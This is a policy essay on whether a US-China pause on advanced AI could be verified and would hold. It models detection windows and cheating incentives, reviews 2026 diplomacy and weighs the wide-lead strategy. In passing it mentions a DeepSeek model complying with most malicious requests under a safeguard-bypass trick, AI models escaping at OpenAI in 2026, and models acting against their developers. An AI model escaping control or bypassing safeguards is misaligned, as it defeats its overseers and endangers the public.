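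Secrecy between companies would not keep methods from the two governments most able to run a hidden project. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would let only people with security clearances work on advanced AI, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter replies that if researchers then found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method, and either could use it in secret. Kokotajlo adds that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

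Secrecy also cannot contain methods that researchers have already published. A hidden project could start with every paper and open-weight model available when governments signed an agreement, so the longer governments wait to sign, the fewer hidden chips the project would need.

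## How long an agreement could hold against a secret advance

Finding a secret AI project helps only if the country that finds it still has time to act. A 1989 US government paper on verifying the START nuclear treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose both countries have paused and the follower secretly starts again. The leader stays ahead only if

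time to detect + time to restart < the follower's catch-up time.

The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its research. If those are twelve months and two months, inspectors have ten months to find the secret project.

### What it takes to deter a breach

In Gan's agreement game, each government chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country before it pays for monitoring.

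| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2, if the rival does not respond in time | 1.0 |

Gan values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other pauses. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and no evidence shows what values governments would actually use.

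Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries advance. With monitoring, inspectors may find the breach in time. The other country then restarts, and both are left with the 1.0 of a race. If q is the chance of timely detection, a secret advance is worth on average

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q).

The expected payoff from cheating equals the 2.5 from cooperating when q, the chance of detection, is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. Cheating would still be worse on average than cooperating if inspectors missed two breaches in three.

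But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. It might cheat because it wanted control more than the example assumes, or because it overrated its ability to hide. A country whose survival depends on the agreement may well consider 32 per cent far too low a chance that cheating will fail.

Better odds cost more. If inspectors would find a breach at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they find it within a window of w months is

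1 − e^(−mw).

A 32 per cent chance of a finding within a 12-month window is equivalent to one finding every 31 months on average. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's prices, 1.5 buys one finding every 18 months. At that rate, a breach on the first day would still succeed about half the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would cost over three times as much as either country would pay.

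### The clock

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause. The gap in ability stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the gap sooner. A project that starts when the pause begins takes 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

A shorter window requires more frequent findings, which cost more. To reach 32 per cent, mw has to be about 0.38. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month (m), so the window (w) must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring required costs more than cooperation is worth.

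A detection standard that works at first can therefore fail later. Suppose inspectors promise to find any breach within a year. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches up in 8.6 months, so if inspectors found the project after ten months, they would meet the standard but the follower would already have caught up. Negotiators could require faster detection as the pause goes on, or end the pause earlier.

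The next table changes one assumption at a time in Gan's 36-month pause.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

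At half the cost, the agreement holds for as long as a secret project would have time to catch up before the pause was due to end, which is until month 31.8.

Shared safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the risk of a 36-month mutual pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, so each country has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Some of the benefit remains as long as checking the safety work adds less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

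All these dates depend on the chosen payoffs. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. If sole control were worth 8 in Gan's game instead of 4, inspectors would need a 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret advance in time, and cooperation would no longer be worthwhile from about month 11.

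With the AI Futures Project's risk estimates in the game, the leader's threat to restart a race is not credible at first, because a race would carry an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and the leader would rather fall behind. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation is worthwhile only from then until month 10.4. If the leader's risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once, or after five months if monitoring costs half as much.

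Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive. If all that mattered were reaching the final milestone first, the follower's secret advance would fail in this example. The 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The more reliable result is that a country has less time to respond when a potential cheater has more compute, even if the gap between their models is no smaller.

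### Followers that do their own research

The clock runs much faster against a follower that does not need to copy. All the followers below start six months behind the leader.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Own research, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after two years | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 18.9 |
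| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never starts |
| None, with equal compute | 100% | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | Never starts |

The monitoring needed to deter a breach is inversely proportional to the window. A follower with equal compute and no need to copy has a window of 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement with such a follower could start if monitoring cost half as much, but it would hold for only about five months by Gan's formula.

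The fast catch-up argument has an awkward implication: the faster rivals can catch up, the more necessary an agreement is and the less likely it is to hold. If rivals would overtake a paused country through their own research, a unilateral pause is at its weakest, but an agreement is also at its hardest to keep. If rivals mostly copy the leader, both a unilateral pause and an agreement could last longer.

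China's position in the table is uncertain, but diffusion probably supplies less than 81 per cent of its progress. If the share is 61 per cent, cooperation stops being worthwhile after eight months, and if it is 41 per cent, after two and a half months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend those periods to about two years and 18 months respectively, based on interpolation between Gan's figures. Cheaper monitoring could therefore matter more than determining exactly how much of China's progress comes from diffusion.

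The leader could cheat too, and Gan's main example assumes the follower would then have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 12.4. Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about this possibility, since the United States has more chips to cheat with.

Gan assumes that a secret project would run at the follower's normal full speed, with all its usual research compute. This probably makes the estimated time too short, because inspectors would make that speed difficult to reach. A government could divert chips in declared data centres, which would be fast but hard to conceal, or use a hidden stock of chips, which would be easier to conceal but much slower.

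Under Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing, inspections that kept an equal-compute rival from secretly using more than a tenth of its research compute would raise its catch-up time from 4.4 months to 11.4. Cooperation would then be worthwhile for about 11 months, whereas without the inspections it could not start. If inspectors also stopped the hidden stock of chips from growing, they would remove the main reason for the time limit, though better methods would still speed up the secret project.

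### Restarting and sanctions

In Gan's game, a government responds to a finding of cheating by restarting AI development. It can do this without anyone else's help, but restarting brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. It is also a drastic response when the finding is unclear. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real inspectors would sometimes be wrong, and a government that restarted over a false alarm would itself wreck the agreement.

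Sanctions suit small or doubtful breaches better. In Gan's game, a penalty of 1.0 for detected cheating would lower the necessary chance of detection from 32 to 22 per cent. But sanctions would not slow a project that already had its chips, and a government that expected to win outright might accept being sanctioned. The United States has also used up some of its leverage by restricting chip sales to China. If an agreement gave China supervised access to American chips, China would risk losing that access by cheating.

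### Destroying the new data centres

Under Plan A, each country would build its new data centres within its rival's reach, in Mongolia and Canada, so that the rival could destroy them in response to a breach. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research nonprofit Forethought, explains that the chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country.

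The plan needs this safeguard because world compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an AI-driven burst of progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a burst that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and in 2040 it could take less than a day, which is too fast for any inspection system that takes months to respond.

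*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, defends the data centres' unusual locations. If each country's data centres were farther from its rival, the two countries might fight over them, or neither might bother to destroy them. Each country would also keep a smaller "cold storage" stock of compute, sized to match the balance of power before the deal.

Forethought doubts that this would work. It could fail if detection took even a few days. The cheating country could also copy its model weights elsewhere before losing its data centres, disable the shutdown mechanism in advance, or send troops to defend the sites. Forethought worries most that the other country would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage the other country from destroying the cheating country's data centres, because it would lose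 its own in return.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would cut its compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. Under Plan A, China would have 20 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States would have 35 per cent. In cold storage, China would have 8 per cent and the United States 80 per cent. Both countries might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and by then those would make up most of the physical economy.

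Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin both economies. Its other, safer suggestion is to stop building chips and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better methods. There would be less compute to race with if the deal failed, and Gan's clock would slow down too. But methods leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Forethought is unsure which approach is better overall, but would start with methods because governments can add data centres later more easily than they can destroy them.

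Plan A's version also needs other countries to agree. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes one reader, Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in a place chosen because it is easy to attack.

### Threatened sabotage

Governments could also threaten to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Supporters call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, with methods ranging from secretly spoiling its training runs to bombing its data centres. Supporters think the great powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

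A government can threaten to attack a secret project with or without a treaty, and a successful attack could gain time without restarting the race. But the government has to find the project first. A state that believes it can finish before anyone stops it may rush ahead, and rivals that doubt they can stop it may join the race. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could also start a war. An agreement would at least make the threat clearer, because both sides would know which sites were declared and what counted as a breach.

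Other countries might still have time to respond after the secret project succeeds. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* points out that the cheat would still have to use its AI to gain power, probably by building robots, chips and drones. In a world with few of these, other countries would notice the buildup and could attack. Under Plan A, robots and data centres would already exist, so the cheat could try to take them over instead. The extra time would help little if the AI could do decisive damage through hacking alone.

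### A race with a final winner

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no agreement of this kind can hold. Rivals usually cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, so a country that cheats today can be punished later. But if the first country to build superintelligence gains permanent control, its rivals will have no chance to punish it. The essay argues that nuclear weapons are different because a country has to use them to win, and its enemies would know within minutes and could strike back.

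The essay relies on the folk theorem, a result in game theory about when players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. Suppose Gan's payoffs applied in every round, and a single breach led to a race in all later rounds. If p is the chance of another round, cooperation pays when

2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p,

which is true when p is at least 32 per cent. According to the essay, the theorem requires some chance that the game will go on forever, but this is a mistake. A game with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round is certain to end eventually, yet in every round the players have a 95 per cent chance of meeting again, which is ample.

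The essay's better point is that one player would choose to end the game with superintelligence and would profit from doing so, rather than the game ending at random. Gan's game already allows for that, because an undetected breach is final and nobody can punish it afterwards. Cooperation can still hold, but it depends on catching the cheater before they win. The equation for the repeated game is the same as the one for monitoring, with the chance of another round in place of the chance of timely detection.

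The essay doubts that anyone could catch cheats, because dangerous research can look like ordinary or safety research until it succeeds. In a reply to a commenter, its author accepts that governments can check chip factories and data centres much more easily than software, but points out that a breakthrough in methods could make a compute limit useless. This is a serious problem for an agreement that stops development just short of superintelligence, as Plan A's pause in 2035 would. If countries stop earlier, anyone who cheats has further to go, which gives inspectors more chances to catch them.

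The essay also argues that because governments cannot know the odds, they should compare the worst regret each choice could bring, and that this comparison favors racing. A country that pauses might lose everything to one that cheats, while a country that cheats risks only a limited punishment. The same commenter objects that AI systems might be the winners, in which case the country that cheated would lose too. A country that races could then also lose everything, and might regret not having kept to a pause that would have prevented it.

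If a lone secret advance carried more than a 34 per cent risk of catastrophe, instead of the 20 per cent in Gan's numbers, it would be worth less than cooperation even with no inspectors. Each country would then want to race only if it expected the other to. But fear may not be enough to keep governments honest. Another commenter on Plan A argues that frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling, and that the first step above it would be less dangerous but still tempting.

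### How long arms control treaties lasted

Rivals can keep agreements for a long time, though the record varies widely. The naval treaty of 1922 largely stopped the building of new battleship fleets until it lapsed in 1936, after which the powers built more warships than ever. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. START and its successor lasted three decades, after nine years of negotiation that ended in 1991, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

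Several of these agreements failed because a government openly walked away. Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty, the United States withdrew from the Iran deal, and Russia suspended New START amid tensions over Ukraine. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, adds that Russia also pulled back from the nuclear test-ban treaty in 2023 and that the United States never ratified it. An AI agreement could fail in the same way even if inspections were perfect and nobody cheated.

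*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also considers this the greater danger. A colleague of the author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening in its first ten years. The author puts the risk that a hidden project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20 per cent. If the risk of collapse or serious weakening were constant, it would be about 7 per cent a year, or 29 per cent over a five-year pause.

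Nuclear treaties probably make AI agreements look easier to keep than they would be. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference, and either side could have taken years to respond. Their treaties are good evidence that hostile governments can accept limits and inspections, but much weaker evidence that such governments would pass up a secret advance that could bring outright victory within months.

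## Whether the United States and China would agree

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither had offered to limit its development of frontier AI. Whether they would agree to such limits depends on what each thinks it would lose and whether it expects the other to comply.

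### What each side would gain and lose

If the United States signed an agreement now, it would give up a lead of about seven months and the chance to extend that lead with its much larger stock of chips. In return, it would get time for safety research without a Chinese company overtaking it. Officials who expect the lead to disappear anyway would be giving up little, but those who expect the new chip restrictions to widen it have a reason to wait.

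For China the incentives are reversed. Its leaders would gain from freezing the gap now if they expect to fall further behind, but they would give up their chance of first place if they expect to catch up. Chinese commentators mostly sound confident. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among them that more American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. China's chip purchases fit that view. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy, because it was building its own chip industry. Bessent also thinks this industry is probably many years behind, in which case China's confidence may be misplaced.

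A freeze might not keep China in second place, because its models could still catch up under either Plan A or the MIRI draft. But China would have fewer chips when the limits ended, so its negotiators would probably object more to a cap on chips than to a ceiling on models.

China would also gain from slowing the leader in AI down. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing to release a model that the company cannot control, because the party believes it has Chinese companies under control. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule.

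A small change to Gan's agreement game shows when these interests leave room for a deal. Gan splits the benefits of advanced AI equally. Suppose instead that a country expects to win a race with probability p, that the race ends in catastrophe with probability r, and that a deal gives the country a share s of the benefits. With Gan's other numbers, including a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe under the deal, the smallest share the country would accept is

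s = [(1 − r)(1 + 4p) − 1.5] / 3.6.

| Country's expected chance of winning | Smallest share if a race carries a 10% risk | 20% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | Any share | Any share |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 63% | 52% | 28% |

If both governments think the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a deal is possible at every level of risk in the table. If each thinks its own chance is 80 per cent, their combined demands exceed what there is to divide, unless they also believe that racing is very dangerous. The percentages are only illustrative, but it makes sense that two rivals who each expect to win would struggle to agree unless both were also afraid of racing.

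Xi seems closer than Trump, who calls the AI companies' warnings a hoax, to supporting an agreement. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that during the September summit Xi said AI must develop under human control.

### What the two governments did in 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI before Trump's second term. Their leaders agreed to start them in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, treated it more as a channel for managing security risks.

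At their Beijing summit on 14 and 15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They set no limits and did not formalise the dialogue then. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the summit produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged.

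On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration. China's Commerce Ministry said the talks took place within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussing AI within trade consultations makes it easier to exchange AI limits for access to chips or lower tariffs, but a quarrel over tariffs could disrupt the AI talks. An agreement on AI development would need experts in weapons inspection and computer security, whom trade ministries seldom employ.

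Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wu found no major breakthroughs, but quotes a Beijing analyst who saw an effort to make the calmer relationship last by giving more of the work to officials below the two leaders.

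An incident channel falls far short of a verified limit, because the government that has the incident decides whether to report it and nothing in the published wording obliges anyone to stop work. In mid-November neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Earlier hotlines have a poor record. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A researcher interviewed for the article also noted that the plan leaves out the companies, which would usually be the first to know about an incident.

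A working communication channel between the two governments would still help a later agreement. If inspectors found something suspicious, the accused government could explain it before the other restarted a race over a false alarm.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. That would be more useful, because a limit on capability needs tests that both sides accept. But sharing methods gives neither side the right to test the other's models. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that a separate November round had taken place.

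Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quoted Bessent giving two versions of the pledge, one that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and another that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The second version might allow an autonomous drone to choose targets in a small battle. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

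Inspectors would find either version very hard to check, because the same software can advise an officer or act alone, and an officer can approve a machine's choice without looking at it. The pledge also covers only how armed forces use AI, so both countries could honour it while developing stronger models at full speed. Bessent made a similar point, saying the pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

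The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relationship, which has survived so far. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

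### What each government wants from talks

Xi gave the fullest statement of China's position at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded and which competes with an American-led group on AI supply chains. He called for openness, which observers took to mean open-weight models, but he also called for more awareness of risk and said that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". He expressed some openness to international cooperation on governing AI. Some experts thought China might restrict open-weight models if they became a security problem.

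A post by the state broadcaster, China Central Television, in late summer was more specific. Observers widely took it as a list of China's conditions for the September talks, and the Center for American Progress quotes its two principles:

- The two sides should distinguish a genuine security threat from "merely technological competition".
- The United States should first prove that any rules bind its own companies, for example by investigating them and submitting their systems for identifying dangerous capabilities to outside audits.

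The first condition would make a general limit on development hard to negotiate. Stronger models are both a possible danger and a competitive advantage, so China could describe almost any limit on training as an attempt to hold it back. Beijing has already objected to measures that might stop it from catching up, according to Lim and Kok. But China has also proposed "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the closest either government has publicly come to offering a limit. The proposal fits a ban on particular abilities, such as self-copying, better than a cap on compute.

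The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition already, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That seems too generous, since the audits are more than a year away and it is unclear whether the federal government is investigating the company. The federal rules for approving new models are also secret, so Chinese officials cannot check how strictly they apply.

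Those secret rules also show that the US government is less opposed to restraint than its public statements suggest. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But in 2026 officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system. It has given officials practice in judging dangerous models, but it covers only releases, so companies can still build stronger models in private.

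In talks with China, American officials have focused on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, and on asking companies in both countries to "police themselves" against cyberattacks. Chinese researchers share some of these concerns. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and that small groups might gain biological capabilities that only state laboratories once had.

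An agreement against misuse of this kind seems much more likely than a mutual pause, since it would leave both governments ahead of everyone else. China would give up more, though, because its best models are open-weight and it uses them to win influence abroad. By itself, the agreement would do little to prevent loss of control inside the companies that build the models.

The Center for American Progress wanted the governments to go further in the September talks and begin discussing how to slow development. The table compares the center's five proposals with what the governments had announced by early December.

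| Proposal | Announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An emergency channel for AI safety | Agreed in September, with few details |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat | None |
| A regular working group on pacing | A general dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Open publication of research on alignment and control | No commitment, though Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing practices |
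| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | None, only the military pledge that Bessent described |

The United States and China have mostly adopted the proposal that restricts them least. Publishing safety research may be the best next step, because the United States could do it without waiting for China.

### Whether China would sign and cheat

In a July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it plans to cheat. They say courts and the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty more or less faithfully, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that China's companies did not. They add that China is behind, so it would gain from slowing everyone else while it sped up. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet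 record on nuclear arms control, and they cite China's habit of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations.

The difference between the two legal systems is the most convincing part of the argument. An American company that received a secret order to break a treaty would have lawyers, shareholders, journalists and whistleblowers to worry about. A Chinese company would have much less protection if it refused. The report that China's spy agency has helped companies smuggle chips also makes it reasonable to plan for cheating.

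The evidence doesn't establish the claim that Beijing has already decided to cheat. China's past conduct on trade may be a poor guide to how it would treat a treaty on a technology that the Communist Party itself might fear. The Center for American Progress replies that the two countries don't need to trust each other, only to understand what could happen if they lost control of AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two countries to recognise shared weaknesses, but not to establish trust first.

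Self-interest is a better reason to expect compliance with an alert system than with a pause. If the Chinese Communist Party thinks that American companies are the main danger and that it can control its own companies, it may see an advantage in getting the United States to stop while China continues in secret. The party would have a strong reason to comply without inspections only if it also feared China's own AI.

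The case for an agreement depends on verification and a credible response to violations, whatever China intends. Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is a good objection to rules on how models may be used, but a weaker one to limits on hardware.

Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time and electricity are not suited to inspections or ceilings either, but they also want the United States to restrict China's access to chips, cloud computing and chip-making equipment. Those controls require officials to know where chips go, and inspectors inside China would usually know more about that than customs officers outside it. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls don't need China's cooperation. But they concede that enforcement is leaky, citing a fraud case in Singapore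 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips.

Their history also supports a different lesson, that an AI agreement would need a response that governments would carry out. By their own account, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to respond. Better inspections would not have fixed that. Forethought's main doubt about Plan A is also whether governments would carry out the response.

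China has its own reasons for mistrust. Its second condition is much like Dodge and Hochberg's complaint, because each side doubts that rules would bind the other's companies. The United States also has more chips it could use to break an agreement, and it has a record of openly leaving agreements. Even American supporters of a slowdown want to stay ahead of China. In a September essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world".

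### Other countries

An agreement between the United States and China would cover about 90 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, based on the AI Futures Project's 2024 estimate. The remaining chips could in principle supply about ten projects the size of DeepSeek. These projects would also need skilled people, and most could not copy new American work if American companies had stopped producing it.

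Third countries would matter more as training needed less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a country with a tenth of the chips needed to match today's frontier would have enough after about 15 months, without buying any more. The MIRI researchers' estimate that the next country would need a couple of years therefore seems reasonable, and perhaps a little long for a well-organised state. The United States and China could manage a one-year pause by themselves, but a pause of three years or more would need other countries to join.

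Some countries would matter from the start for other reasons. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Without their help, the two signatories could not control the chip supply. Countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, would also have to admit inspectors, or a signatory could rent chips there for a secret project.

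Competition between the United States and China for partners complicates an agreement. At a conference in Shanghai in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times. If the two powers reached an agreement, each could bring in its partners. Until then, in Dodge and Hochberg's view, China's new organisation is a way to spread technology to China and its allies while imposing delays on the leader.

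Britain has proposed a broader arrangement. In a speech on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

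The compact's most useful contribution could be its independent checks. If G20 members accepted outside testing of their companies' models, they would train some of the staff and develop some of the common standards that a later treaty would need. Disclosure rules could also extend the incident channel between the United States and China to other countries. The G20 includes the United States, China, South Korea and the European Union, but not Taiwan, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

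However, the compact's four subjects do not include a limit on how capable AI may become. The G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding law, so either the United States or China could weaken the text or ignore it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Britain is also waiting for other countries before it binds its own companies.

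## Keeping a wide lead instead of an agreement

An agreement needs China's consent, but the United States can try to slow China down without it. Under the wide-lead strategy, the United States would restrict China's access to chips and American models, let its own companies keep advancing, and try to extend its lead from months to a year or two.

### The case for a wide lead

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is the fullest recent defence of the strategy. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so when an American company releases a model with important new abilities, Chinese companies cannot match it until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government has done too little and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI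 around the world, and the Chinese military uses near-frontier systems for hacking.

Anthropic expects a long American lead over China to make AI safer. In a close race, it thinks, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks safety talks with China would go better if the United States had a large advantage.

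The strategy also depends on a judgement about who should build the most powerful systems first. Repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to replace them. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers take less care over safety. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any results from safety tests. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

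These figures are good evidence about misuse but weak evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help criminals can still act against its developer. The worst publicly known escapes by AI models in 2026 happened at OpenAI, though Chinese companies may disclose less.

The strategy is older than the paper. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States needed a healthy lead over China to leave room for safety work. According to *the leopold model analysis and reactions*, the essay forecasts that AI could speed up its own development by 2027, and that a frightening period would follow, which ends well if the "good guys" hold the power. Later that year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would gain an advantage by moving quickly and denying rivals chips, then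 share the benefits with countries that supported it.

Amodei returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay. He wrote that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the "critical period" for building extremely powerful AI probably falls within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Democracies could then use their lead to build AI more carefully.

Anthropic wants a lead partly so that companies can slow down without falling behind, while the US government wants one for economic and military benefits. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and calls for fewer barriers to innovation, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

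### How far policy could widen the lead

Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months measures a lag, but a government planning a pause needs to know the catch-up time, and a policy can lengthen one much more than the other.

Gan estimates how several policies affect catch-up time. In the full model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better security and action against copying, raises that to 14.9 months. Gan models chip controls in two ways. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3 months.

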